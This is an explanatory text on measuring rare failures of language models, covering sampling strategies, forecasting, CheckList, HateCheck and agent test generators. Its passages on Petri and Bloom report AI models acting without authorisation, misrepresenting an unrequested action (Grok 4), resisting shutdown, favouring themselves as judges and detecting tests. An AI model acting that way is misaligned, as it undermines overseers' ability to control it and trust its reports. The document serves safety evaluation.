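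Google found violations of its content policies, such as harmful or obscene answers, on fewer than one in 7 million different queries that produced an Overview. A team would have to check about 21 million randomly chosen queries and find no violations to support that limit. Even at that rate, a billion different queries could produce about 140 violations, and Google receives billions of queries a day.

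Ordinary factual errors are far more common than policy violations. At the request of the New York Times, the startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions. The Times article, republished in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), reports that 85% of the answers were accurate in October and 91% in February, after Google upgraded the underlying model. Google objected that the benchmark contains errors and does not reflect what people search for.

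The article also says that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, which is probably too high. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, a figure that Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025) traces to company data from January 2025. That is about 570 million searches an hour, and 9% of them would be about 51 million wrong answers, but only if every search produced an Overview.

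Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for only 13.7% of them. Using that share lowers the estimate to about 7 million wrong answers an hour. The estimate is still rough, because trending queries are not typical of all searches and benchmark questions may be harder than everyday ones. If the true error rate were a tenth as high, there would still be about 700,000 an hour.

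A failure rate also depends on which outputs are included and what counts as a failure. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,610 health questions in September 2026 and got an AI Overview for 3,481 of them. Doctors had written a list of criteria for each question, and some lists named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that an answer should avoid. A language model graded the Overviews for those questions and marked 22.2% of them as containing the named claim.

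This is more than a million times Google's figure of one in 7 million, but the two are compatible because they measure different things. Google counted policy violations across all kinds of queries, while Agnoli and colleagues counted particular medical errors on questions where doctors had foreseen them. Someone worried about medical advice would learn little from Google's figure. A team therefore has to decide which failure it is looking for, and in which outputs, before working out how many to check.

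### Random sampling and sampling by category

A team that suspects failures are concentrated in one kind of request can test more requests of that kind. Software engineers have studied this approach since the 1980s as partition testing, in which the tester divides all possible inputs into categories and runs at least one test from each. In random testing, the tester ignores the categories and draws inputs at random from the full set.

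Simulations by Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, suggested that random testing was often more effective for the effort involved than partition testing, which most engineers had expected to be clearly better. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, also found that dividing the inputs brought surprisingly little benefit, and tried to work out when it would help.

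Suppose a support assistant fails on 0.2% of requests, and the team can run only 100 tests. If it samples requests at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%.

Now suppose the team suspects that the failures are concentrated in requests about tickets whose holder has died, which make up 1% of the total. It runs 50 tests on these requests and 50 on everything else. If all the failures are in the small category, the assistant fails on 20% of the requests there, and the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.8⁵⁰, which is more than 99.99%. If all the failures are among the other requests, the 50 tests on the small category can't find any, and the chance falls to about 10%.

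The even split still helps if the team's suspicion is only partly right. If only a tenth of the failures are in the small category, the assistant fails on 2% of requests in that category, and the even split finds a failure about 67% of the time. The even split does better than random sampling whenever the assistant fails more often in the small category than elsewhere. It does worse when the assistant fails less often in that category.

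Weyuker and Jeng showed mathematically in *Analyzing Partition Testing Strategies* (1991) that partition testing can be better than, worse than or as good as random testing, depending on how the failures are spread over the categories. It works best when some category contains only inputs that fail, since a single test there is then enough to find a failure.

Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the Relationship Between Partition and Random Testing*, found that if the tester gives each category a share of the tests equal to its share of the inputs, the chance of finding a failure is never lower than with random sampling. In the example, this means one test on the small category and 99 on the rest. The chance of finding a failure is then 20% if all the failures are in the small category and 18% if they are all elsewhere.

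Proportional sampling is always at least as likely as random sampling to catch a failure. With random sampling, the chance that one test finds no failure is the average of the categories' success rates, weighted by their size. With proportional sampling, the rates are multiplied together, so the corresponding figure is their weighted geometric mean, which is never larger than the ordinary average. The benefit is small here because a 1% category gets only one test in 100.

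Ntafos (2001) notes in *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing* that later research concentrated on this proportional method. Nair, James and colleagues (1998) defended partition testing more broadly, arguing in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were wrong.

Separating the task of finding failures from that of showing they are rare resolves much of the disagreement. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing is more valuable when testers draw the categories narrowly around failures they expect. They thought that, as usually practised, it had little value for gaining confidence from passing tests.

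By the rule of three, if all 100 random tests pass, the team can say that the overall failure rate is below 3%. If all 100 tests in the even split pass, the overall rate could still be almost 6%, because only 50 of them covered the other 99% of requests. The even split is better for finding problems with unusual tickets, but it gives weaker evidence that the assistant is safe in general.

A team can use a random sample to estimate the overall failure rate and run extra tests on suspicious categories to find failures, as long as it keeps the two sets of results separate. If the extra tests find ten failures in 50 requests about deceased ticket holders, adding these results to the random sample would make the assistant seem to fail far more often than it does. To combine the results, the team can weight each category's failure rate by that category's share of real requests, as with the slices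 in the previous section.

### Repeated answers to the same request

Testers can also use their budget to repeat prompts, since a model may answer a request well several times before answering it badly. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) measured how much testers can miss when they check only a few answers to each prompt. The study used AIRBench, a benchmark of 5,694 prompts in risk categories taken from regulations and company policies. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, gave five responses to each prompt in one run and 150 in a later, separate run. An automated grader decided whether each response was unsafe.

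| | Qwen, 5 responses per prompt | Qwen, 150 responses per prompt | Gemma, 5 responses per prompt | Gemma, 150 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that were unsafe | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe response | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

For Qwen, sampling each prompt more times barely changed the share of unsafe responses, but it roughly doubled the number of prompts that produced at least one. The estimate of the share was already precise with 28,470 responses, and more sampling does not tend to raise or lower it. However, a prompt counts as failing if even one of its responses is unsafe, so each extra response gives it another chance to fail. If a prompt produces an unsafe response 2% of the time, there is a 90% chance that five responses will all be safe, but only a 5% chance that 150 will all be safe.

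Repeating prompts therefore adds little to an estimate of the overall failure rate, so a developer who wants that rate should test new prompts instead. For example, 150 answers to each of 20 prompts make 3,000 outputs, but they cover only 20 requests and cannot show that the failure rate in real use is at most 1 in 1,000. A developer does need to repeat a prompt to find out whether that particular request can ever go wrong.

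Running every prompt 150 times took more than 850,000 responses per model. Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen had not failed in the first run, 790 (16.0%) produced an unsafe response in the second. Broadwater and Broadwater asked whether the first five responses to each prompt could show which prompts to run more times, so that these failures could be found without rerunning all 4,923.

Their method describes each prompt by an embedding of its text and by 35 simple features, such as its length, punctuation and use of negation. XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, then learns from the first run which features go with unsafe responses. To keep the test fair, the researchers divided the prompts into five parts, with prompts of the same intent in the same part. They trained the program on four parts, scored the fifth, and repeated this until every prompt had a score. They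 then ranked the prompts that had not yet failed from highest score to lowest.

In the top tenth of this ranking for Qwen, 201 of 493 prompts (40.8%) failed in the second run. That is 2.54 times the 16.0% expected from a random choice, a ratio the researchers call lift. For Gemma, the lift was 1.87. The method found about a quarter of Qwen's hidden failures with a tenth of the follow-up work.

Most of this gain does not require machine learning. Ranking Qwen's prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed gave a lift of 2.40. A team that finds a failure can therefore do well by trying similar requests many times. Putting the longest prompts first did worse than chance for Qwen but helped for Gemma.

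The other three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth, so a prompt with a low score can still be unsafe. The grader's errors also matter more as the number of tries grows. One of the researchers scored 200 responses by hand and agreed with the grader on 80% of them. If a grader wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, at random, it would flag about 14% of completely safe prompts at least once in 150 tries. Some of Qwen's hidden failures may therefore be false alarms, and a person should read the flagged responses before a team acts on them.

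### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Counting failures uses little of the information in a test, because a query with a 1% chance of a bad response usually looks the same in the count as one with no chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then used the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest among many more queries.

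The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises as p rises. It also spreads out very small probabilities, which would otherwise all sit close to zero. If ψₙ is the score that only one query in n reaches, the method assumes that for large n

log(1/n) = aψₙ + b

The researchers fit a straight line, with constants a and b, to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to a larger n and convert the predicted score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)). The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, these values follow one of three known distributions, and the method assumes the Gumbel distribution.

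Suppose a team tests 1,000 queries and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Between these two points, −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is three quarters of its earlier value. If the straight-line trend continues, it falls to three quarters again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. It would be about 5.2 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 3.9 for the riskiest in 100,000, giving probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%. The team can make this forecast even if it has never seen a bad response.

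To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous topics, meant to draw out harmful technical information. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For efficiency, they mostly measured the probability that the tested model would give one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate from its word probabilities without generating responses. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training.

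The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was much larger, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. But many of these probabilities were tiny, so even a large relative error may make little practical difference. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer who relies on them may release an unsafe model.

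Because the line depends on only ten queries, a few unusual ones can tilt it. Forecasts were off by an average factor of about 100 with 100 test queries and about 20 with 1,000. A related task was to forecast how often a query would exceed a given elicitation probability. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets reduced the typical error in that task from a factor of about six to about two and a half. Much of the error therefore came from which queries happened to be in the test set, and a developer usually has only one.

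Forecasts were more accurate in an experiment closer to real use. The researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each response contained a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They were also right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would produce the harmful information in more than half of its responses. This approach takes a lot of computation because it needs many responses to every query.

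Elicitation probabilities also show how a large number of small risks can add up. If n queries each get one response, the chance of at least one bad response is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Someone who sends 10,000 queries, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad response, has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

Jones and colleagues forecast for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they tested. They think the method should extend to billions, but that is hard to check before release. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. This assumption can fail, as with the question about eating rocks, which practically no one asked until it became famous. People trying to misuse a model will also change their queries when the first ones don't work. The method is therefore more useful for estimating how a known risk grows with use than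 for kinds of request that nobody has thought to include.

### Failure rates too low to test

For some systems, even one failure in a million is far too many. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered computers that control aircraft, which are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test to show this would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

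Engineers often make hardware more reliable by adding backups. If two parts fail independently, each once in 10,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli argued that this reasoning does not work for software. Programs that different teams write for the same task may fail on the same difficult inputs. To show that the programs fail independently enough, engineers would need to do as much testing as they were trying to avoid. The same objection applies to using a second language model to check the first, particularly if both were trained on similar text.

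Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using a different calculation. They asked what someone with no strong prior opinion about a program should believe after seeing it run for some time without failing. The answer is that the program has only about a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without a failure. A version of this argument works for outputs. If every failure rate seems equally likely at first, the chance that the next N outputs are all acceptable after n clean ones is

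(n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

After 3,000 clean outputs, the chance of another 3,000 is about 50%, and the chance of another 100,000 is about 3%.

Someone with good reason to trust the program beforehand could be more optimistic. Littlewood and Strigini considered several such reasons, including a careful development process, experience with similar products and mathematical proof. They accepted that these can add confidence, but found none strong enough to justify claiming a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

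Unlike aircraft computers, language models can run as thousands of copies at once, so producing billions of outputs is mainly a question of money. Judging those outputs is harder. With a grader that catches 80% of failures, a developer would need 3.75 billion outputs to show that a failure occurs less than once in a billion. Even if the grader wrongly flagged only one acceptable output in 10,000, people would have to read 375,000 false alarms. The test requests would also have to match future use closely enough to include even the kinds that occur once in a billion requests.

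For failures this rare and serious, a developer needs protection that does not depend on the model behaving well. If an assistant must never refund more than 100, the payment software can reject any larger amount. Engineers can then test that short piece of code or prove it correct, which is far easier than showing that the model will never output a larger amount.

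## How do test suites check one property at a time?

A random sample of outputs shows how often a model fails overall, but it may contain only a few sentences with negation, such as "I can't say I enjoyed the flight". To learn whether a model understands negation, a tester has to write sentences that contain it and score them separately. *Beyond Accuracy* introduced CheckList, the best-known method for doing this. CheckList was designed for programs that each did one job, such as deciding whether a review was positive or negative, and developers have since extended the approach to chatbots and agents.

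### The CheckList grid

CheckList starts with a grid. Each row is a capability, something the model must be able to do with language, and each column is a type of test. The tester writes one or more tests for each cell where the combination makes sense.

The suggested rows are vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos, names of people and places, fairness, the order of events, negation, what pronouns refer to, who did what to whom, and logical consistency. Testers are expected to add rows for their own task, such as refund limits for a support assistant.

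A minimum functionality test is a set of short, simple inputs with known answers. For example, a program that judges sentiment should not call "The food is not poor" negative. An invariance test edits an input in a way that should not change the answer, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

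### From template to failure rate

Testers can write many cases at once with a template, which is a sentence with slots. One of CheckList's negation templates is "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]". A tester might put "didn't" and "can't say I" in the first slot, "love" and "like" in the second, and "food", "flight" and "service" in the third. The combinations give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service".

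All 12 sentences are negative, so the tester writes down the right answer only once. A program then sends each sentence to the model and counts the wrong answers. If the model labels nine of the sentences positive or neutral, its failure rate on this test is 75%. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on Google's commercial sentiment service, which failed 76.4% of the cases.

Lengthening the word lists takes little work, and 20 entries in each slot would give 8,000 sentences. CheckList also uses a language model to suggest entries. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests words such as "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative lists.

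The resulting percentage is a share of the template's sentences, so it shows that the model handles this construction badly, but not how often customers use it.

### Metamorphic relations

In a minimum functionality test, the tester knows the right answer because they wrote the sentence to have that answer. Invariance and directional tests avoid the oracle problem because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. For example, a tester can take 500 real, unlabelled tweets, swap the place names and compare the program's outputs before and after. If an output changes from positive to negative, at least one of the two is wrong, even if the tester can't tell which.

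Software engineers call a rule about how the outputs for related inputs should compare a metamorphic relation. A classic example is sin(x) = sin(π − x), which lets a tester check a program that computes sines without knowing the sine of any particular number. If s(x) is the program's positivity score for a tweet x, and x′ is the same tweet with an insult added, CheckList's directional test requires that

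s(x′) ≤ s(x) + 0.1

The rule allows movements of up to 0.1, so very small changes don't count as failures. Google's service broke this rule for 34.6% of tweets. In the invariance tests, changing a place name changed Google's prediction for 20.8% of tweets, and adding a random web link or user name changed Amazon's for 24.8%.

A program that labels every tweet positive passes all the invariance tests, so testers also need some cases with known answers. Invariance tests also assume that changing a detail, such as a place name, leaves the correct label the same. This may not hold for every input, since a tweet about flights to Cuba can have political overtones that one about Canada lacks.

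Language models can also give different answers to the same input. If a model answers a yes-or-no question one way 95% of the time and the other way 5% of the time, two runs will disagree 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). A tester who changed a name between the runs might wrongly attribute the difference to the name. To avoid this, the tester can first send each input twice unchanged and measure how often the answers differ.

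### Negation in 2019 and now

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services in November 2019, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews. On benchmark sentences with negation, BERT was 91.5% accurate and RoBERTa 93.9%. The table shows how often each system failed four simple negation tests.

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
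|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 95.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

The commercial services nearly always failed when the negation came at the end or was far from the word it applied to. The second row is unfair to BERT and RoBERTa, which had learned only the labels "positive" and "negative" and so did badly on all neutral sentences. Without that row, RoBERTa's failure rate ranges from 2.6% to 30.2%, so it could handle some forms of negation well. BERT's 91.5% on the benchmark is harder to reconcile with its 84.8% failure rate on sentences that end in a negation. Probably few benchmark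 sentences had that form, or those that did contained other clues to the right answer.

All five systems are now obsolete. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) ran similar sentiment tests on two early chat models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models classified 86–94% of the original sentences correctly. When the prompt contained no worked examples, GPT-4o passed 84–88% of the altered cases for each capability, and Gemini passed 74–90%. Gemini did worst on the order of events, where it got 13 of 50 cases wrong. Each capability had only 50 cases, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

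Current models still have trouble with some kinds of negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and negated them, so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" Almost any answer except "Madrid" is then correct, so a tester only has to check whether the answer changed. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. Otherwise, they repeated the answer that the question had ruled out. Among the six open models, repeated answers were more common when the model was more confident of its original answer.

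The questions covered facts, logic puzzles and images, and the researchers checked that each negated version was grammatical and unambiguous. But people rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. The result therefore doesn't show that these models misread half of all complaints containing "not".

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly between negations that used a prefix, as in "unlikely", and negations with the same meaning that used the word "not". A suite with only one negation template could therefore make a model look much better or worse at negation than it is.

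### Two user studies of CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues also studied whether CheckList helps people find bugs. They first held a five-hour session with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service in the table. The team already tested the service thoroughly, with its own benchmarks for negation and emojis, and had fixed many bugs that customers had reported.

The team thought of about 30 tests and had time to build about 20. These tests revealed many bugs the team had not known about, some of them in capabilities that its benchmarks already covered. The team also thought of tests the researchers had missed, such as tests for hashtags like "#IHateYou" and for complaints that depend on what a customer expects, like "There was no AC". However, there was no comparison group, and the team might have found new bugs in five hours of concentrated testing even without CheckList.

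The second study did compare groups. The researchers gave 18 people with experience in language technology two hours to test a version of BERT that decided whether two questions meant the same thing. Six had no guidance, six had the list of capabilities, and six had both the list and the template tools. The table shows the average per person.

| | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
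|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

A bug counted as serious if the participant rated it at least 3 out of 5, which meant it was worth investigating and fixing. Someone who had written none of the tests later rated the bugs again and reached almost the same totals.

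Most of the gain seems to have come from the list, which reminded people what to test. With templates, people produced about 40 times as many cases per test but found only 0.7 more serious bugs on average, a difference that could be chance with six people in each group. However, the researchers saw people without templates test the right idea but miss the bug because they tried too few variations.

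### HateCheck and the need for opposites

A template works only if everyone agrees on the right answer, and such agreement is difficult for hate speech. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a test suite for programs that detect hate speech. The researchers drew up 59 possible tests from earlier research and from interviews with 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They kept 29, leaving out topics such as humour, where people disagree about what is hateful.

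Eighteen of the tests cover different ways of expressing hate, including threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 cover harmless text that resembles hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" or a post that quotes an insult to condemn it.

The researchers wrote 3,901 cases, most of them from templates, and five trained people labelled each one. For 99.4% of the cases, at least four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed the other 22 cases and all other cases made from the same templates, which left 3,728.

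They then tested two commercial programs and two research models. Google's Perspective recognised 89.5% of the hateful cases, but correctly cleared only 3.8% of those that negated a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and 15.6% of those that quoted hate to condemn it. A moderation system that relied on Perspective would have penalised many people objecting to abuse.

The other commercial program, SiftNinja, labelled almost everything harmless. It therefore cleared 96.2% of the negated cases but recognised only 9.0% of the hateful ones. The first score alone would wrongly suggest that it handled negation very well. A good score on harmless text means little without a good score on the hateful text it resembles.

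*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) later ran the suite on language models. Llama-3 was wrong on 37% of the negated cases, averaged over several definitions of hate speech, whereas Perspective and the two research models had been wrong on 87–96%. But Llama-3 was wrong on 94% of posts that quoted hate to condemn it, so progress on one property did not carry over to the other.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten languages, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extended it to languages of Southeast Asia. In one set of Vietnamese tests, nine models recognised nearly all examples of most kinds of hate but correctly classified only 25–63% of sentences with harmless swearing. Every score on the swearing test is a multiple of one eighth, so the test probably had only eight sentences, each worth 12.5 percentage points.

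### One model and five test writers

Röttger and colleagues show how much care a good suite can take to build. In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) measured how much the result depends on who writes the tests. They tested a Microsoft program for detecting offensive content that did well on an ordinary test set of 10,000 items. Five people each wrote 18 to 25 templates, following the same written guidelines.

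The program failed 38.0%, 20.1%, 28.2%, 26.4% and 34.1% of the cases from the five people's templates, in order. Each person's templates produced tens of thousands of sentences, so random variation in how the slots were filled can't explain the differences. They came from the constructions and vocabulary each person thought of.

We therefore can't conclude from these figures that the program misses 38% or 20% of offensive content. Such figures are more useful for comparing two versions of a program on the same suite. Even then, the choice of templates can affect the comparison, because a template that is hard for one model can be easy for another.

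The writers produced five to seven templates an hour, and a full set took between half a day and two days. They found it hard to start from nothing, and they could not tell which templates were exposing failures because they got no results while they worked. It is also unclear when to stop, since nobody knows how many rounds without new bugs would justify calling the program sound. The team later retrained the program on some of the generated sentences, which reduced its failures, but those sentences no longer provide an independent test.

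### Tests written with language models

Language models can do much of the work of writing tests. In AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg introduced in 2022, a language model proposes tests likely to expose bugs in another model, and a person gives feedback on them. The 2024 survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* reports that this made people five to ten times more effective at finding bugs. A later version, AdaTest++, gave people more help with organising their findings and testing their own hunches about where a model would fail.

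*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process for customer-service agents. A language model first plays the customer in 24 exploratory conversations. Another step extracts the rules the agent states in its replies, for example that all flights in a reservation must be in the same cabin class. A model then writes a test for each rule.

It also writes variations by combining a rule with one of 91 instructions, such as leaving out a required detail. A variation can move a request across the line between what a rule allows and what it forbids. For instance, a customer is allowed to move both flights in a booking to economy, but not just one. Testing close to such a line is called boundary testing, a long-established way to find errors in ordinary software.

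There are too many combinations of rules and instructions to try them all, so the software favours instructions that have already produced usable tests, while still trying others. It also chooses rules unlike those it has already covered. A language model then judges each conversation.

The researchers generated 1,176 tests for airline, banking, retail and telecom agents. On the tests they considered valid, the original agents failed 15 runs, and a human expert confirmed a real fault in 12 of them. Ten of the 12 came from the variations, which made up only about half of the tests.

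For fewer than a quarter of the rules they tested, the suites included both cases where the agent should agree and cases where it should refuse. For the other rules, they could not distinguish an agent that applies the rule from one that always refuses or always agrees, which is the problem SiftNinja illustrated. A deeper weakness is that the method takes the expected behaviour from the agent's own replies. If an agent always tells customers the wrong deadline for cancelling, the method may write tests that require that deadline. It is therefore better at detecting changes in a new version's behaviour than at showing that the first version was right.

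### Petri and Bloom

Some properties, such as honesty under pressure, may show only over a long conversation. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for testing them. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, called a seed instruction. A language model called the auditor plays the user in a conversation with the model under test and invents the results of any tools that model uses. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. A second model, the judge, scores each transcript for traits such as deception and flattery, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

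Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. In some scenarios, models working inside an invented company found evidence of wrongdoing and reported it to outsiders without being asked. The researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models reported less often when they had less freedom to act, when the company's leaders were not involved, and when the wrongdoing was less serious, though some still tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy.

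Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seed instructions to 181, ran each with two auditors, and had three judges score every transcript. Reading the transcripts showed that Grok 4, one of the models tested, sometimes took an action nobody had requested and then misrepresented it when questioned.

Petri tests for many kinds of bad behaviour, while its companion Bloom measures how often one of them occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. A model first reads a description of the behaviour and works out what would count as an example. It then invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. Next, it acts out each scenario with the model under test, playing the user and any tools. Finally, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and Bloom reports the share that scored at least 7.

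The researchers used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including resisting shutdown and encouraging a user's delusions. In a closer study of whether models favour themselves when asked to judge, Bloom ranked four Claude models in the same order as an earlier Anthropic test did. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less when it was allowed more reasoning, mainly because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry.

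As with templates, the results depend on the person or model that writes and runs the tests. One planted behaviour was becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Models with and without this behaviour differed by only about one point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, but by about six points when other models did. Bloom is also unsuitable for questions with an objective answer, such as whether code works, because the judge may not be able to tell.

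In May 2026, Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The third version, released at the same time, lets researchers modify the auditor and the model under test separately. Anthropic says an add-on called Dish makes tests more realistic by using a released product's real instructions and surrounding software. Meridian Labs says this brings the results closer to how the released agent would behave.

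The current Bloom is built on Petri. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Bloom turns a description of a behaviour into seed instructions and a scoring scale, which Petri's auditor and judge then use. It includes more than 20 ready-made behaviours, and users can edit the generated scenarios before running them.

### Invalid and repetitive test cases

Generated tests can be wrong. Many older tools changed a word in a sentence on the assumption that the meaning would stay the same. *AEON* (2022) found that many of the resulting sentences meant something different or read unnaturally, which led to false alarms. For example, a synonym lookup might turn "The tickets were cheap" into "The tickets were shoddy". A sentiment model would be right to change its label from positive to negative, but the test would record a failure.

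If v is the share of valid cases, f is the failure rate on them and g is the failure rate on invalid cases, the suite reports

vf + (1 − v)g

A suite of 1,000 cases might contain 800 valid ones and 200 invalid ones. If the model fails 5% of the valid cases and half of the invalid ones, the suite records 40 + 100 failures, or 14%. If an update then halves the failure rate on valid cases to 2.5%, the reported rate falls only to 12%, and the team might not realise how well its fix had worked.

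Lin and colleagues measured validity by having a separate language model check the tests against the agent's instructions, tool code and reference documents, which the test writer had not seen. These materials supported the expected behaviour in 62.7–83.3% of the AdaT² tests, depending on the type of agent, compared with 47.7–68.1% for an earlier method called AgentEval. Many of AgentEval's unsupported tests checked for good conversational practice, such as asking for a missing detail, that the company had never specified. These figures are approximate, since the checking model agreed with a human expert on 85% of a sample of 60 tests.

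Invalid cases can also make a model look better than it is. Anthropic revised Petri's scenarios because many models could detect that they were being tested. The revision placed opportunities for bad behaviour later in the conversation, among ordinary material. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the opportunity, so their lower scores were not evidence of restraint. Bloom's judge can rate each conversation for realism and validity, so researchers can leave out the worst ones.

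A suite's overall failure rate also depends on how many sentences each template produces. Suppose a suite has two templates, and a model passes all 900 sentences from the first and fails all 100 from the second. Its failure rate is 10%. If the tester adds words to the second template until it produces 300 sentences, and the model fails them all, the rate rises to 25% even though the model has not changed. Testers can avoid this by reporting each template's failure rate separately or by averaging the rates with equal weight.

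Like messages from the same conversation, similar cases also provide less information than their number suggests. Bloom has a diversity setting, and at 0.2 a suite of 50 conversations consists of ten different scenarios with five versions of each. If n is the number of cases, m is the number of versions per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same scenario, the suite is about as informative as

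n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the 50 conversations are worth about 17. If the versions always give the same result, they are worth only ten. Testers should use this smaller number when they calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

### Planting known faults

A suite may find no failures because the system is sound or because the tests are weak. Engineers can tell which by adding faults to a copy of the system and checking whether the suite detects them. This is called mutation testing, and the share of added faults the suite detects is its mutation score.

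Lin and colleagues made eight faulty copies of the airline agent and eight of the retail agent, each with one passage of its policy rewritten to require different behaviour. A test counted as detecting a fault if the original agent passed, the faulty copy failed, and the planted change caused the failure. They compared AdaT² with AgentEval and a simpler method, in which a language model wrote tests directly from the exploratory conversations.

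| | Airline tests | Airline faults detected | Retail tests | Retail faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaT² | 300 | 8 of 8 | 276 | 4 of 8 |
| AgentEval | 90 | 5 of 8 | 83 | 2 of 8 |
| Direct writing | 126 | 6 of 8 | 83 | 1 of 8 |

AdaT² had two to three times as many tests as the others, which may explain much of its advantage. All three suites missed the same four retail faults, including a change to the accepted reasons for cancelling an order and a change to the rules for transferring a customer to a person. A team could use these misses to decide where to add tests.

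Even a perfect score on eight faults leaves a lot of uncertainty about a suite's detection rate. A suite that detects only 69% of such faults would still catch all eight about 5% of the time. Planted faults also tend to be easier to detect than real ones, because a rewritten policy can affect every relevant conversation. If an agent breaks a rule in only 1% of conversations, running each of 13 tests for that rule once has about a 12% chance of revealing the problem.

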